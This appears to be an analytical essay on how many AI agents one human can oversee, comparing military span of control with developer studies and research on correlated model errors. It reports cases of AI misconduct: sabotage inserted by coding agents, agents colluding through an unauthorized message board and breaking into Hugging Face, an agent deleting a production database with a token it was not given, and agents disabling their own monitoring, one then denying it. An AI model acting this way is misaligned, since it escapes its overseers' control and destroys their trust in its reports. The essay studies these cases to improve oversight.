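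The swarm is a unit of 250 robots, but the operator's span of control is closer to the number of tactics in progress at once, just as a lieutenant with 38 soldiers directs four squads. The operator can probably see that the robots have surrounded the building, but may well miss that one robot has mistaken a door for a window. A swarm's size is therefore weak evidence about how many agents a person can oversee when each agent's work must be checked separately.

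Alerts are another way to help one person oversee many agents. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2003) describes software assistants that warn a human controller when reported events threaten the plan. The researchers built one assistant for a handful of cooperating robots and another for Army small-unit operations, with hundreds of people, robots and vehicles spread over a wide area. They adapted the monitoring to each plan and to the controller's preferences, so the controller did not have to watch everyone. But the assistant can only react to reported events, and because it checks them against the existing plan, it would be less useful if the plan was wrong.

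### Developers who run several coding agents

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, provides more direct evidence about language-model agents. In June 2026, the researchers interviewed 14 people from their own research organization, half of them PhD interns and the rest engineers, managers and senior researchers. All had at least four years of coding experience and had run several AI sessions at once at least ten times. On average, they spent about 45% of their coding time working this way.

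Eight of the 14 people usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. The most they had ever run at once ranged from three to eight. One engineering manager described giving small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. But the manager had trouble with more detailed work, and after concentrating on one session could no longer remember or find the instructions for another. The number of agents a person can handle can evidently vary a great deal between tasks.

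The developers had started using parallel sessions to fill the time they spent waiting for a single agent, but they soon had no spare time left. One developer with five or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it, and compared this to coding full-time again. This developer had reached the fan-out limit and was well past the 70% at which the drone operators' performance declined.

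Eleven of the 14 developers kept the work manageable by dividing code and tasks so that agents would not change the same files. One developer found that reconciling the results of overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks in sequence. The developers also arranged windows so they could see every session at a glance, and kept written records of what each agent had tried. Even so, several failed to notice for some time that an agent was waiting for an answer or had hit an error.

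Long and colleagues then built a tool that works out which tasks depend on one another and suggests how many agents to use. It also records what each agent does and shows all the agents on a dashboard that highlights those needing attention. In August 2026, 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried it. Each worked on two similar small projects of six tasks each, spending 20 minutes on one with the tool and 20 minutes on the other without it. Half used the tool first.

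| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
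| Trusted the results (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 4.69 |

The developers completed tasks 63% faster with the tool and ran about one more agent at their peak. That peak rose by only 41%, so extra agents probably do not explain the whole improvement, and better planning may account for some of the rest. The comparison may also understate the benefit, because six of the eight developers who used the tool first applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it.

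The changes in the last three rows were not statistically significant. A group of 16 is too small to rule out a modest gain in control, but any gain was much smaller than the improvement in noticing when agents needed help. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the results easier to verify, nine of the 16 saw no difference, four preferred the tool and three preferred working without it.

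The tool flags an agent as needing attention when the agent has finished, asked a question, hit an error or become stuck. It doesn't flag an agent that is working steadily on the wrong problem. One developer said that with the tool they tended to "just keep going forward" and inspect the agents' work less deeply. Two others said that switching between sessions without the tool had helped them remember what each agent was doing. The tool made that switching unnecessary, which may also have made it harder for them to step in.

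The developers did not have to review any code during the trial. The researchers checked that completed tasks matched real changes in the code, but did not measure whether the developers could tell good work from bad. The trial is therefore good evidence that a tool can raise a person's productive span by about one agent over 20 minutes, but not evidence about the oversight span. Measuring that would take a trial with planted errors.

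### Strain and approval without checking

Before the trial, 14 of the 16 developers said switching between sessions was mentally taxing, and 11 said they had missed changes in an agent's status. In the earlier interviews, one developer said that running several sessions got their brain "fried quickly", and another said they felt like a quarterback and found the work a little more tiring. These are self-reports from people who chose to work this way, so they show that the strain is common among such developers but don't measure how much it affects their judgment.

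A tired supervisor with a long queue can save the most time by checking less. The blog post *the human is the new bottleneck*, which applies the research on robot operators to AI agents, describes approving one agent's output because nine others were waiting. The queue gets shorter whether the supervisor is working faster or less carefully, so a short queue is no more reassuring than the high approval rates in the scenario by Richard and colleagues.

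*Coding with "Enemy"* (Ye, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people approve bad work. In this experiment, more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage. According to Long and colleagues, 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common cause was minimal code review, at 67%, followed by plausible cover stories at 22% and trust from routine use at 11%.

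Sabotage is harder to catch than an ordinary mistake because the saboteur tries to hide it. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a person can oversee as many agents as they can keep up with requests from. It also suggests that warnings help less than they seem to when the people who receive them have stopped reading closely.

*the human is the new bottleneck* suggests two remedies. Developers can raise neglect time, for example by having agents ask one good question at the start instead of five vague ones later, and by letting agents with a proven record run unattended. They can also lower interaction time with summaries that a person can judge in ten seconds. Both would relieve the strain, but a summary that leaves out an error only helps the supervisor approve bad work faster.

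### Fewer than ten agents, or hundreds

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, writes in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that a human can keep agents' behavior good and accurate only in a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". Above that, he thinks no person or group could keep track of everything the agents are doing, and he wants large swarms outlawed. A speaker quoted in *The Orchestration Tax is You* similarly says nobody can manage twenty agents in their own head, and the essay adds that someone running twenty may feel completely busy without getting twenty agents' worth of finished work.

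Davenport does not explain how he arrived at ten, but the fan-out formula makes it plausible for some kinds of work. Suppose an agent works alone for eight hours. If checking its work takes five minutes, one person could run 480 ÷ 5 + 1 = 97 agents. If a proper check takes an hour, the limit is 480 ÷ 60 + 1 = 9. Agents that can work alone for longer therefore raise the limit only if checking their work does not take proportionally longer. No single number is likely to suit every task. Ray reaches a similar conclusion in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, using a theoretical model in which the best team size depends on the team's environment.

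Even with fewer than ten agents, one person cannot read everything they write. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about five. They also cite Anthropic's figure of roughly 3,200 words of output for one user request, which takes about 13 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Reading the output of one request to each of nine agents would therefore take about two hours. Anyone who supervises nine agents relies partly on summaries, selective reading or trust. They would probably notice if an agent misunderstood its task, but might miss a wrong assumption in the middle of a long record.

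The opposing view is that a person can oversee far more agents by not trying to follow each one. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish three kinds of human oversight: auditing work afterward, monitoring it as it happens, and steering it. Davenport is mostly concerned with monitoring. An auditor does not have to keep pace with the agents and can check a sample of their work.

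Suppose agents have finished 200 pieces of work, ten of which contain serious errors, and a person carefully checks 20 chosen at random. The person has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one error. If all ten errors have the same cause, finding one may be enough to find the rest. But on average the sample contains only one of the ten, so the check misses the other nine. Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate how often agents go wrong, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous mistake, and an audit may come after the damage is done.

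Summaries and automatic checks can cover all the work. *OrchVis* describes a design in which the user first approves a set of goals, and the system attaches conditions that a program can check. For a trip to San Francisco, one goal might be a confirmed ticket for under $400. The user sees progress toward each goal but not the steps, unless two goals conflict, as when the flight arrives too late for an evening show. The system then suggests fixes and pauses only the affected work. A person could supervise many agents this way if few of their goals conflicted.

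The user would not notice if nobody had turned a requirement into a condition. For example, an inaccessible hotel would pass if the system never recorded that the traveler uses a wheelchair. The summary score can also mislead. It adds the share of essential conditions that the plan meets to a weighted share of the optional ones. With a weight of 0.5, a plan that meets three of four essential conditions and all the optional ones scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, while a plan that meets every essential condition but no optional ones scores only 1. The system separately reports whether a goal has been achieved, so the user can avoid this mistake by checking that first. *OrchVis* leaves tests with users to future work, so it offers more support for the idea that summaries could help than for any particular number of agents.

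Davenport's best evidence against relying on summaries and alerts comes from an OpenAI test of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work individually. By his account, they found a way to communicate through an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, highlights a point from the journalist Ezra Klein's interview with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, which is that none of the agents checked in with a human at any stage. A supervisor who waited for questions would have had nothing to do, and the agents would have scored very well on neglect time.

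A limit of ten agents per person, which would have required 120 supervisors for 1,200 agents, might have helped if the supervisors had read the agents' raw records. The board held almost 60 messages and files for each agent, so a supervisor who read the raw records of ten agents would probably have come across some of them. A supervisor who read only finished work might have seen nothing unusual, even with a single agent. An automatic alert could have caught the first message that one agent left for another, however many agents were running, if someone had thought to forbid such messages and someone was ready to act on the alert.

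## How copyable software agents differ from soldiers

When a platoon loses a soldier, the army has to find and train a replacement, who then needs time to get to know the squad. A developer can start another copy of an agent in seconds, with all the same abilities. Copying removes several of the constraints that shape military units, and a supervisor who can rewind an agent has more time to correct its mistakes. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so 40 of them may provide hardly more independent judgment than two.

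### Starting, replacing and adding agents

An agent team does not need extra members to cover losses, as a squad does, because its supervisor can replace a failed agent. Removing the extra members makes the unit smaller but barely changes the span of control, since a squad leader with two fire teams directs two team leaders whether each team has four soldiers or five.

Copying also changes how a supervisor learns what subordinates can do. A lieutenant has to learn the strengths of each squad leader separately. A developer can test one agent on a few hundred old tasks, and the results should hold for every copy with the same model, instructions and tools. The developer can therefore use one evaluation to decide how closely to check 50 agents, which should let one person oversee more of them. But the results may no longer apply if the developer switches to a new model. Agents also learn less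 from practice than soldiers do. Lattimer and colleagues point out that agents often fail to carry lessons from one task to the next, even with a memory system. A lieutenant can check a squad less as it improves, but the owner of the online shop with the wrong delivery dates may have to check an agent's fiftieth repair as closely as its first.

The speed at which a team can grow is more dangerous. An army that adds ten platoons of 39 soldiers must also find and train 120 lieutenants, platoon sergeants, squad leaders and fire team leaders, which takes months or years. A developer can go from 4 agents to 400 by changing one number, and the change adds no supervisors. The table applies the earlier invented figures to the shop: one piece of work an hour from each agent, a serious error in one piece out of twelve, and six proper checks an hour.

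| Agents | Share of work the owner can check | Serious errors that get through per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 40 | 15% | about 3 |
| 400 | 1.5% | about 33 |

The owner can oversee six agents in every row. Fast growth makes that limit very easy to exceed but does not lower it. Checking everything 400 agents produce would take 67 people. The owner could start 67 checking agents instead, but they would help only if they did not make the same mistakes as the workers.

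A growing team may also take on work that nobody planned to check. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), describes an experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They found 266, about half of them outside the core directories, the only places where a comparison group of separate agents was told to look. The extra flaws were useful, but a supervisor who had planned to check only the core directories would have had about twice as many findings to deal with than planned.

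### Pausing, rolling back and rerunning

Lattimer and colleagues also mention that people can roll agents back, replay them and fork them (start several copies from the same point). Suppose the agent repairing the shop's confirmation email misreads an instruction at 10:00 and the owner notices at 11:00. If the system saves the agent's state every few minutes, the owner can restore the version from 9:55 and reword the instruction. The restored agent has no memory of its mistake and would probably repeat it under the original wording. The owner can also start three copies from 9:55 with three different wordings and keep the best result.

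Soldiers can repeat an exercise, but they remember the first attempt, and nobody can repeat a battle. Armies therefore have no equivalent of rollback, which widens the oversight span because a supervisor who notices an error an hour late may still be able to correct it. But rollback doesn't let the supervisor check more work per hour. If the shop had twelve agents, unchecked work would still pile up at six pieces an hour. Pausing the agents solves this only by reducing their output. Twelve agents that work every other hour average six pieces an hour, the same as six agents that never stop.

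Restoring an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies. A coding agent doing a routine job in a test environment found that some login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and searched an unrelated file for an access token that would let it do so. The deletion destroyed the company's live database and its backups, and 30 hours later the founder was still working to restore service.

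Rewinding that agent by ten minutes would not have restored any data, but a backup would have, if the company had kept one that the agent's token couldn't access. Rollback helps a lot when agents work on a copy of a website, but hardly at all when they make payments, delete files or send messages to customers.

### Why 40 copies may count as two

Because software agents are easy to copy, a supervisor can give the same question to many copies and accept the most common answer. This works well if the copies make mistakes independently, because a few wrong answers will rarely outnumber the right ones. But even different models often make the same mistakes.

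*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this with multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of models. For each pair of models, the study took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
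| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. So although better models make fewer mistakes, a second good model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Kim and colleagues also simulated what this would mean for job applicants. Each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used language models, about 20% got none. Something similar could happen with a panel of 20 checkers, since an error that gets past the first may well get past the rest.

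The usual way to express this loss is the effective number of independent judgments. Let r be the correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 if one agent's mistake gives no information about whether the other is wrong, and 1 if they are always wrong together. If n agents each make a judgment with variance V, the average of their judgments has variance

V × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

The average of m independent judgments has variance V ÷ m. The two are equal when

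m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

This m is the effective number. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. For 40 agents with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 40 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.5) = 40 ÷ 20.5, or about 1.95, so the 40 agents count as about two.

| Correlation | 4 agents | 40 agents | 400 agents | Upper limit |
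|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 | 400 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.95 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A group of agents can count as at most 1 ÷ r independent judgments, where r is the correlation between the agents' judgments. At a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two, and going from 40 agents to 400 costs ten times as much and adds about a twentieth of an independent judgment.

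A correlation of 0.5 may be slightly too low for copies of one model. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 in repeated answers from the same model. Forty answers count as 1.85 independent answers at a correlation of 0.53, and as 1.03 at 0.97. The answers are correlated because some questions are harder for the model than others. If its most likely answer to a question is wrong, asking again usually produces the same wrong answer.

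The formula applies when several agents judge the same question. If 40 agents each translate a different product description, the shop still gets 40 translations. Correlation therefore limits how much confidence a supervisor should take from the agents' agreement, but not how much work they can do.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested the formula on a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual abilities would have reached about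 94%.

Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Keeping only the best model from each company did not help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Some of these errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. But the nine models also counted as only two independent judges on a separate test with fixed right answers, so ambiguity is probably not the main explanation.

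Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, reach a similar result with 28 models and 174,384 votes on yes-or-no questions. In their mathematical model, when voters share errors, adding more voters cannot reduce the error rate of a majority vote below a certain minimum. Accounting for shared errors also improved their predictions of how well real committees of models would perform, raising the R² from 0.840 to 0.967 (1 is a perfect fit).

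### What shared errors do to the oversight span

Suppose 40 agents each have a 5% chance of making a serious mistake in a job. If their mistakes are independent, a job contains two on average, and 87% of jobs contain at least one. If the agents are copies that always fail together, 95% of jobs contain no serious mistakes, and in the other 5% all 40 agents make one. The average is still two per job, but the supervisor sees a long run of good work and then a complete failure. A lieutenant can usually send one squad to help another that has gone wrong, but when all the copies fail together, their supervisor has no unaffected agent to send.

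The complete failure is also harder to notice from the agents' reports. If one of the shop's five agents stores local time and the others store universal time, the conflict will probably show up when the supervising agent combines their work. If all five use local time, their reports agree, and a supervising agent that runs on the same model may make the same assumption and miss the error. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A supervising agent can't catch an error it shares with its subordinates, even if it supervises only one.

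But shared errors are the easiest to catch if the supervisor has an independent check. If all 40 pieces contain the same mistake, an owner who places a single test order for Auckland will find it. The owner can then correct the shared instructions, which every copy will follow immediately. If the mistakes are independent, checking six of the 40 pieces finds only 15% of them on average. Correlated errors therefore reduce the number of agents a supervisor can oversee by having them check each other, but can increase the number if the supervisor tests the results some other way. Real copies fall between these extremes because they also make some mistakes individually.

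### How copies settle on one idea

Copies can also share a way of approaching a problem. Lattimer and colleagues use the term "idea basin" for a line of reasoning that a system settles into and does not leave. They compared three ways of organizing GPT-6.1 Sol agents on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions.

| Organization | Share solved | Equivalent number of problems |
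|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% | 8 |
| Team of four | 57% | 13 |
| Phased organization | 78% | 18 |

The independent agents did worst. Independent thinking may still be valuable, but working separately doesn't guarantee it. Copies of one model tend to find the same approach most promising, so several may try the same failing approach even if they never communicate.

Letting agents talk to each other can help, since one may spot another's mistake, but it also makes their views more alike. Suppose six agents are looking for the cause of the wrong delivery dates. Five suspect the database and one suspects the courier's holiday calendar. A summary of their findings will probably give the database most of the space, and in the next round the sixth agent may join the others. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a large agent system for mathematics, warns that when many proposals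 are variants of one idea, a less common but truly different one may disappear before any agent has explored it properly. Models can also give up correct answers under pressure from a majority. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that models that did very well on a simple visual test when working alone began to answer confidently but wrongly once they faced a majority.

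In the phased organization, agents explore alternatives to the first line of reasoning, and a team checks each promising answer. Exploring gets the agents out of an idea basin, and checking stops them from accepting a new idea just because it is different. Both take extra computing, which may account for part of the improvement. The step from 13 problems to 18 could also be partly luck. Even if the phased organization solved everything the team of four did, plus five more, a gap that one-sided would occur by chance one time in 16, the same odds as five coin tosses all landing the same way. The difference between 8 and 18 is much harder to explain by luck.

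*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) gives examples of rules that could have a similar effect. Under one rule, three agents must take different approaches, such as algebra and geometry, and push each as far as possible before comparing results. Under another, if the team agrees early, one agent must look for a way the shared answer could be wrong, and the others may reply only with mathematical evidence.

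*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) uses a simple model to show how much herding slows agents down. Suppose a task has twelve stages, each takes an agent an hour on average, and everyone can build on the first success. Four agents that search differently finish in about three hours. If they herd into two groups whose members duplicate each other's search, they finish in about six, the same as two agents. In one of the paper's experiments, agents that communicated did better than a single agent, but no better than the same number working separately, who were scored as successful if any one of them succeeded. That scoring favors separate work, because outside a benchmark somebody has to recognize which attempt succeeded.

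Copies don't always converge on the same work. The 45 agents in Anthropic's search for security flaws gradually specialized and built their own tools. The separate agents, in a much smaller search, found 21 flaws, including nine that the large group had missed. A large codebase has many places to look, and an agent that can see where others have searched has a reason to look elsewhere. The same study found weaker results when agents each held part of the information needed for a decision. According to 冷眸, most groups struggled to combine the parts, and even the best reached the right answer only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information.

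Spreading agents over different approaches gives the supervisor better evidence but more to understand. Ten reports on different methods take longer to compare than ten reports on the same method, so a supervisor who wants independent ideas may have to oversee fewer agents.

### Discipline and accountability

A lieutenant does not have to watch soldiers every minute, partly because soldiers have other reasons to do their duty. A soldier who disobeys a lawful order can face a court-martial. One who cuts corners loses the respect of the people they live with, and one who falls asleep on guard may die, along with their friends. These pressures do not always work, and officers of the musket era kept their men packed together partly because some would otherwise have run. But the pressures still apply when the lieutenant is elsewhere, so they probably let one person lead more soldiers.

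Agents can't be court-martialed as soldiers can. A developer can delete an agent that behaves badly, but this is unlikely to deter the other copies, which usually have no memory of the deletion and may not care about it. Lattimer and colleagues caution that agents lack people's incentives and motivations. The developer can also retrain the model, but that is more like changing a drill for the whole army than punishing one soldier.

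OpenAI described two incidents in October 2026 that show how much a supervisor can lose if an agent does not respect monitoring. Agents doing routine coding work weakened the company's systems for monitoring them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both cases the agent considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent later denied what it had done. OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). It suggested they might be a case of "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

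Two incidents don't establish how often this happens. They are also imperfect evidence that agents need something like military discipline, because the agents may have misunderstood their instructions, and the threat of punishment does little to prevent honest misunderstandings among soldiers. The false denial is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Whatever the cause, an agent that can switch off an alarm can reduce the number of agents its supervisor is able to oversee without the supervisor knowing. An owner who can watch 20 agents with alerts might manage only three without them, and an absence of alerts looks the same whether the work is going well or the alarm is off. The safest arrangement is to run the monitoring where the agents have no permission to change it.

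Permissions give software an advantage over an army. The lieutenant who bans fire north of the mill has to trust the squad to obey, but an operating system can block an agent from opening a file. One supervisor can therefore oversee more agents, because there is no need to watch for actions that are impossible. This works only for limits that somebody has thought of and set correctly. The PocketOS agent could delete the database because it found a token that gave it far more access than its task required.

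Permissions also do little to settle disputes between agents. 冷眸 writes that in Anthropic's experiments with conflicting goals, more capable agents sometimes locked accounts or shut down programs before working out what was causing the conflict. Telling agents to be more suspicious of each other made them dismiss correct objections, while telling them to be more open made them easier to manipulate. People handle this partly by trusting some colleagues more than others. 冷眸 thinks agents likewise need identities, reputations and a way to settle conflicts quickly.

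Soldiers and agents also differ in accountability. A lieutenant answers for everything the platoon does, but squad leaders and team leaders also answer for their own parts, so each has a reason to check the work before passing it on. With agents, all the responsibility stays with people. Aquino writes that the founder of PocketOS accidentally deleted his company's database, then clarifies that his agent did it. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls for research on how organizations assign responsibility after an agent's error. Until that is clearer, someone solely responsible for 40 agents has good reason to run fewer than that person could keep busy.

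### Soldiers with the same training

Armies also try to make their members alike. Recruits learn the same drills, and officers study the same manuals and give orders in the same five-paragraph format. If the manual is wrong, every platoon that follows it will make the same mistake. In a small example from the Army's 1961 squad trial, leaders of undivided squads tended to defend a position by putting everyone in a line. People conform too, and Dolan's article compares the models' behavior with a distortion of human judgment that psychologists identified seventy years ago.

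The reply is right that soldiers are far from independent, but their errors are probably much less correlated than those of copies. Kohli also estimated the effective number for people, using groups of ten who had labeled the same sentences as the models. Ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people, depending on the set of sentences. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the nine models. These people were not soldiers, and a squad that has trained together for a year would presumably think more alike than strangers. Kohli also judged people against a majority of people, which may make them look better than they are.

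Shared training also seems to leave plenty of variety among officers. In the Army's test of commander's intent, company commanders' responses to unexpected events matched their battalion commanders' intent only about half the time. This was a failure of coordination, and copies of one model might have done better. But officers who differ that much are unlikely to all overlook the same danger.

Soldiers in different places also see different things. If the lieutenant's map shows a bridge that no longer exists, the squad that reaches the river will find out, whatever its members learned in training. Agents can get some of the same benefit if each has different evidence, such as a test order from a different country. If five copies all work from the same mistaken specification, they have no separate evidence to reveal the mistake.
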